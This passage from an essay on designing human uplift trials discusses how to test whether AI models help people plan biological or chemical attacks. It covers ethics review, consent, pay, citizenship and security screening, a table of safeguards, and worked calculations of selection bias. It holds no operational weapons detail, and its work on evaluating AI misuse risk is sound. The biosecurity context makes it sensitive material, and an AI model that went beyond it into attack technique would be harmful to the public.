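The rule is poorly suited to assessing harm to third parties, because its central test concerns risks to the people being studied. Under the rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research. The example given is an effect on public policy, so a board could argue that a participant's misuse of a new skill is different. But a board could also approve a trial without considering such misuse, and a trial done entirely on paper might look low-risk because nobody handles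 anything dangerous.

Biosafety committees review physical hazards such as infection and accidental release, including hazards to the surrounding community, but they aren't set up to judge what a participant might do a year after the trial.

The advisory board that Hong and colleagues used comes closer. Its members included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized publication. The board was not fully independent, because two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it, and one of the two was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. Authority over publication also comes too late to affect what participants learn. A trial that recruits by stratum would do better to let such a board reject or shrink a stratum before enrollment begins.

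### Consent, pay and citizenship

A team may want to withhold some of the study's purpose, either to avoid attracting people for the wrong reasons or to keep expectations from affecting performance. Under the Common Rule, a board can approve incomplete disclosure only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without it, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers should tell participants afterwards what was withheld.

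Gupta and colleagues concealed the AI model's identity behind the invented name FarSite, but participants knew that they were planning attacks. That seems reasonable, because the model's name hardly affects a volunteer's risk. Concealing the connection to weapons would be much harder to justify, because volunteers who don't know about it can't weigh the possible legal trouble or stigma. Those risks also make it doubtful that the study qualifies as minimal risk.

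If a team has disguised a dangerous procedure as several unrelated exercises, participants would learn from a full debriefing how the exercises fit together. The team can avoid this by disclosing the general purpose before consent and leaving the technical connections out of both that disclosure and the debriefing.

High pay can lead people to accept risks that they would otherwise refuse. American guidance treats payment as a recruitment incentive, not as a benefit that offsets a study's risks. Hong and colleagues, who paid an hourly wage and a completion bonus, told participants that they could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example of experts who earn $200 an hour for an eight-hour test. At that rate, the 156 hours of sessions in the Boston trial would come to $31,200 per person. Few people would withdraw halfway through for that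 much money, and applicants would have a strong reason to conceal anything that might disqualify them.

Smaller bonuses would reduce the pressure on participants to stay in the study, but they would also make participants less like determined attackers, since milestone bonuses are one of the few ways to reproduce an attacker's persistence. Researchers could pay bonuses for progress within a session and none for staying until the end of the study, so that participants never lose a large sum by leaving.

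Screening by citizenship sometimes has a legal basis. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a hypothetical evaluator that drops its human comparison group because only "US persons" could take part and approvals would take six to twelve months. The rules generally do not cover published information, so a trial that uses textbook techniques may not need to screen by citizenship.

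Citizenship is a crude test of intent. Screening by it also excludes many skilled people, since roughly a third of new science and engineering doctorates from American universities go to people on temporary visas. Most of those excluded would come from the experienced stratum, which is already the hardest to fill. Gupta and colleagues asked registrants for their citizenship and for their military and organizational affiliations, but they don't report whether they turned anyone away on those grounds.

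### Safeguards in published trials

Researchers have reported using some safeguards, while others remain proposals:

| Safeguard | Status | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval and written consent | Reported by Hong and colleagues | Harm to people outside the trial |
| Vetting of participants | Reported by OpenAI, and by Gupta and colleagues to confirm eligibility | People with bad intentions and a clean record |
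| Biosafety training | Reported by Hong and colleagues | Deliberate misuse afterwards |
| Harmless substitute materials | Reported by Hong and colleagues | Manual skills that transfer to dangerous work |
| Work confined to computers | Reported by OpenAI and by Gupta and colleagues | Dangerous information in plans and chat logs |
| A different process and pathogen for each stage | Reported by OpenAI | General skill at finding such information |
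| Full details only for approved readers | Proposed by practitioners in Paskov and colleagues | Leaks from those readers |
| One stage per participant | Proposal only | Participants who compare notes |
| A shared record of who has joined which trials | Proposal only | Another sensitive list to protect |

Substitute materials and paper exercises limit different risks. In the Boston trial, participants learned real techniques but worked with human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers also supplied the DNA for the virus task, so nobody had to carry their own product from one task to the next. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants learned no manual skills but planned nearly the whole attack, from acquiring resources to evading security. Someone who took part in both kinds of trial would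 have practiced the techniques and studied how to use them in an attack. This is a drawback of keeping a standing list of volunteers and the reason for a shared record of participation.

Each of these safeguards also makes the trial less realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a harmless agent may imitate the real process imperfectly, and many of the practitioners consulted for it were highly doubtful that paper planning resembles a realistic attack. OpenAI confined its participants to supervised five-hour sessions for security reasons. That probably made little difference, since 98 of the 100 finished in time. OpenAI also turned off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis tools, which it said could have made the model noticeably more useful, so the trial may understate the uplift for an attacker who has those tools.

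OpenAI and Hong and colleagues disconnected the stages, but each participant could still attempt all of them. Giving each person only one stage would more effectively limit what anyone learns, but it would make the estimates much less precise. If a trial of 150 people divides them among five stages, each stage gets 30, and the standard error for uplift at that stage rises from 6.8 to about 15 points in the proportional design. The team also could not tell whether the same people pass every stage, which it needs to know to estimate completion. A compromise is to give each participant two stages in varying pairs, which lets the team measure how performance on any two stages is related without teaching anyone the whole chain.

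Researchers could also ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, though neither Hong and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues describe doing so. An agreement could stop a careless participant from posting a plan online, but it would do little to stop someone who intends to commit mass murder. It should never prevent participants from reporting a concern to the ethics board.

### Checks for work with regulated pathogens

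Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens face much stricter rules. In the United States, anyone who needs access to a listed pathogen or toxin must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. The law bars several groups, including fugitives, unlawful drug users, people with serious criminal convictions, and most nationals of countries that the government designates as sponsors of terrorism. For the most dangerous category, employers must also assess a person's suitability before granting access and monitor it while access continues.

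The biological scenario in the study by Gupta and colleagues involved a bacterium that laboratory workers need federal approval to handle, but that requirement doesn't apply to a volunteer who plans an attack with it on paper. Hong and colleagues list no security check among their eligibility rules, which seems proportionate for novices working with harmless materials. The case for checks is stronger when a trial gives experienced people an unrestricted model.

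Copying the laboratory rules would give less protection, however, because a laboratory can revoke a worker's access to a pathogen, but a trial cannot take back what participants have learned. Checks can also fail. Investigators concluded that an Army scientist with authorized access to the pathogen carried out the 2001 letter attacks, though he died before prosecutors filed charges. The suitability rules came later, partly in response to the attacks.

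When a screen looks for a very rare trait, most of the people it rejects are harmless. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 is malicious, and a check catches 90 percent of malicious applicants but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 2,000 applicants, it would reject about 100 harmless people, although there is only a 2 percent chance that the pool contained anyone malicious. The check might still be worthwhile if the potential harm is great enough, but those 100 people are unlikely to be a random subset of the applicants.

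### How screening changes the estimate

Suppose the three-stratum trial requires a reference from an employer or university. This excludes people who taught themselves laboratory skills at home, who may benefit more from AI because they have no colleagues to ask. In this invented example, the rule affects only the partly trained stratum:

| | Has a reference | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Share of partly trained attackers | 50% | 50% |
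| Uplift from AI | 12 points | 28 points |
| Admitted to the trial | Yes | No |

The true uplift in this stratum is 20 points, but the trial will measure 12. Its estimate for the whole attacker model will center on 10.8 points instead of 14, even though the team has filled all 60 places in the stratum. If screening removes a fraction $e_h$ of the people in stratum $h$, the resulting bias is

$$w_h e_h\left(\Delta_h^{\text{admitted}} - \Delta_h^{\text{excluded}}\right)$$

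which here is 0.4 × 0.5 × (12 − 28), or −3.2 points. This is a special case of the bias within strata described earlier, with a known cause. If the excluded people had the same uplift as the others, the bias would be zero however many of them the rule removed.

Weighting can help only if some self-taught people are admitted. Suppose the rule allows exceptions, and the stratum ends up with 55 people who have references and five who taught themselves. Giving each of the five a weight of 6 and each of the 55 a weight of about 0.55 would restore the right balance on average, but the standard error of the overall estimate would rise from 6.8 to about 9.7 points.

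The team can still show how much the missing group could change the result. In this example, self-taught people make up 20 percent of the attacker model. If their uplift could be anywhere from 0 to 40 points, the target effect lies between 8.4 and 16.4 points, before allowing for chance error. To make this calculation possible, a team should publish how many people it turned away for each reason and, where privacy allows, their stratum. It won't know how many people saw the screening requirements and never applied.

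Recruiting only people who already have security clearances is the extreme form of screening. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that such people may know more about the subject than many attackers do. Stratifying by knowledge would correct for part of the difference if enough cleared people with little knowledge volunteer. It would not correct for other traits that go with a clearance, such as a stable career or long practice at following procedures. Those traits could make AI more or less helpful, and a trial of only cleared people can't show which.

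### Recruiting people who resemble attackers

If screening out attacker-like people biases the estimate, a team might consider deliberately including them, because volunteers differ from attackers in more than skill. An angry, isolated person may use a chatbot quite differently from a contented student with the same training.

Criminologists have found that offenders can behave differently from the usual study volunteers. In a small study published in 2015, the psychologist Claire Nee and colleagues had former burglars and students carry out mock burglaries of the same house. The former burglars searched more systematically and took fewer but more valuable items. This supports recruiting people with relevant experience, but it provides little evidence about attitudes, because the former burglars differed from the students mainly in their experience of burglary. There is also no comparable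 pool of former biological attackers.

The case against recruiting by attitude is stronger. Selecting people with extremist views could raise the chance that a participant later attempts an attack from one in a million to much closer to one in a thousand, and the trial would be teaching those people. Applicants would have good reason to lie about their views, and honest answers would create a far more damaging record than a list of laboratory skills. The recruits would also still differ from attackers in the most important way, because most people with extreme views never attack anyone.

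Researchers would probably learn little from the trial in return. As in the comparison of recruitment channels, a trial of 150 people split into halves could reliably detect only a very large difference in AI's effect. A sensitivity analysis like the one described earlier would cost nothing and put nobody at risk.

Gupta and colleagues had participants plan attacks while role-playing attackers with assigned motives. In three of the four domains, participants played a lone attacker with a misogynist "incel" ideology and a budget of $7,500. The researchers considered that ideology a poor fit for nuclear weapons, so participants in the nuclear domain played a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000. Such role-play can change which risks people are willing to write into a plan, but it is less useful in a laboratory, where success depends on technique and patience.

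Within each domain, everyone had the same role whether or not they had AI, so the role doesn't distort the comparison between arms. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the role made any difference. A future trial could test this by randomly giving half of each arm a role and the other half a plain description of the task. With the same 150 people, it could estimate the role's overall effect on performance about as precisely as the effect of AI, but detecting whether the role changes the benefit from AI would require a much larger trial.

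Matching participants on skill alone is sensible for most trials. Adding role-play to planning exercises is reasonable if participants know about it before they consent. Former offenders could perhaps take part in cybersecurity trials, since some already work legally as security testers and would learn little from the tasks.
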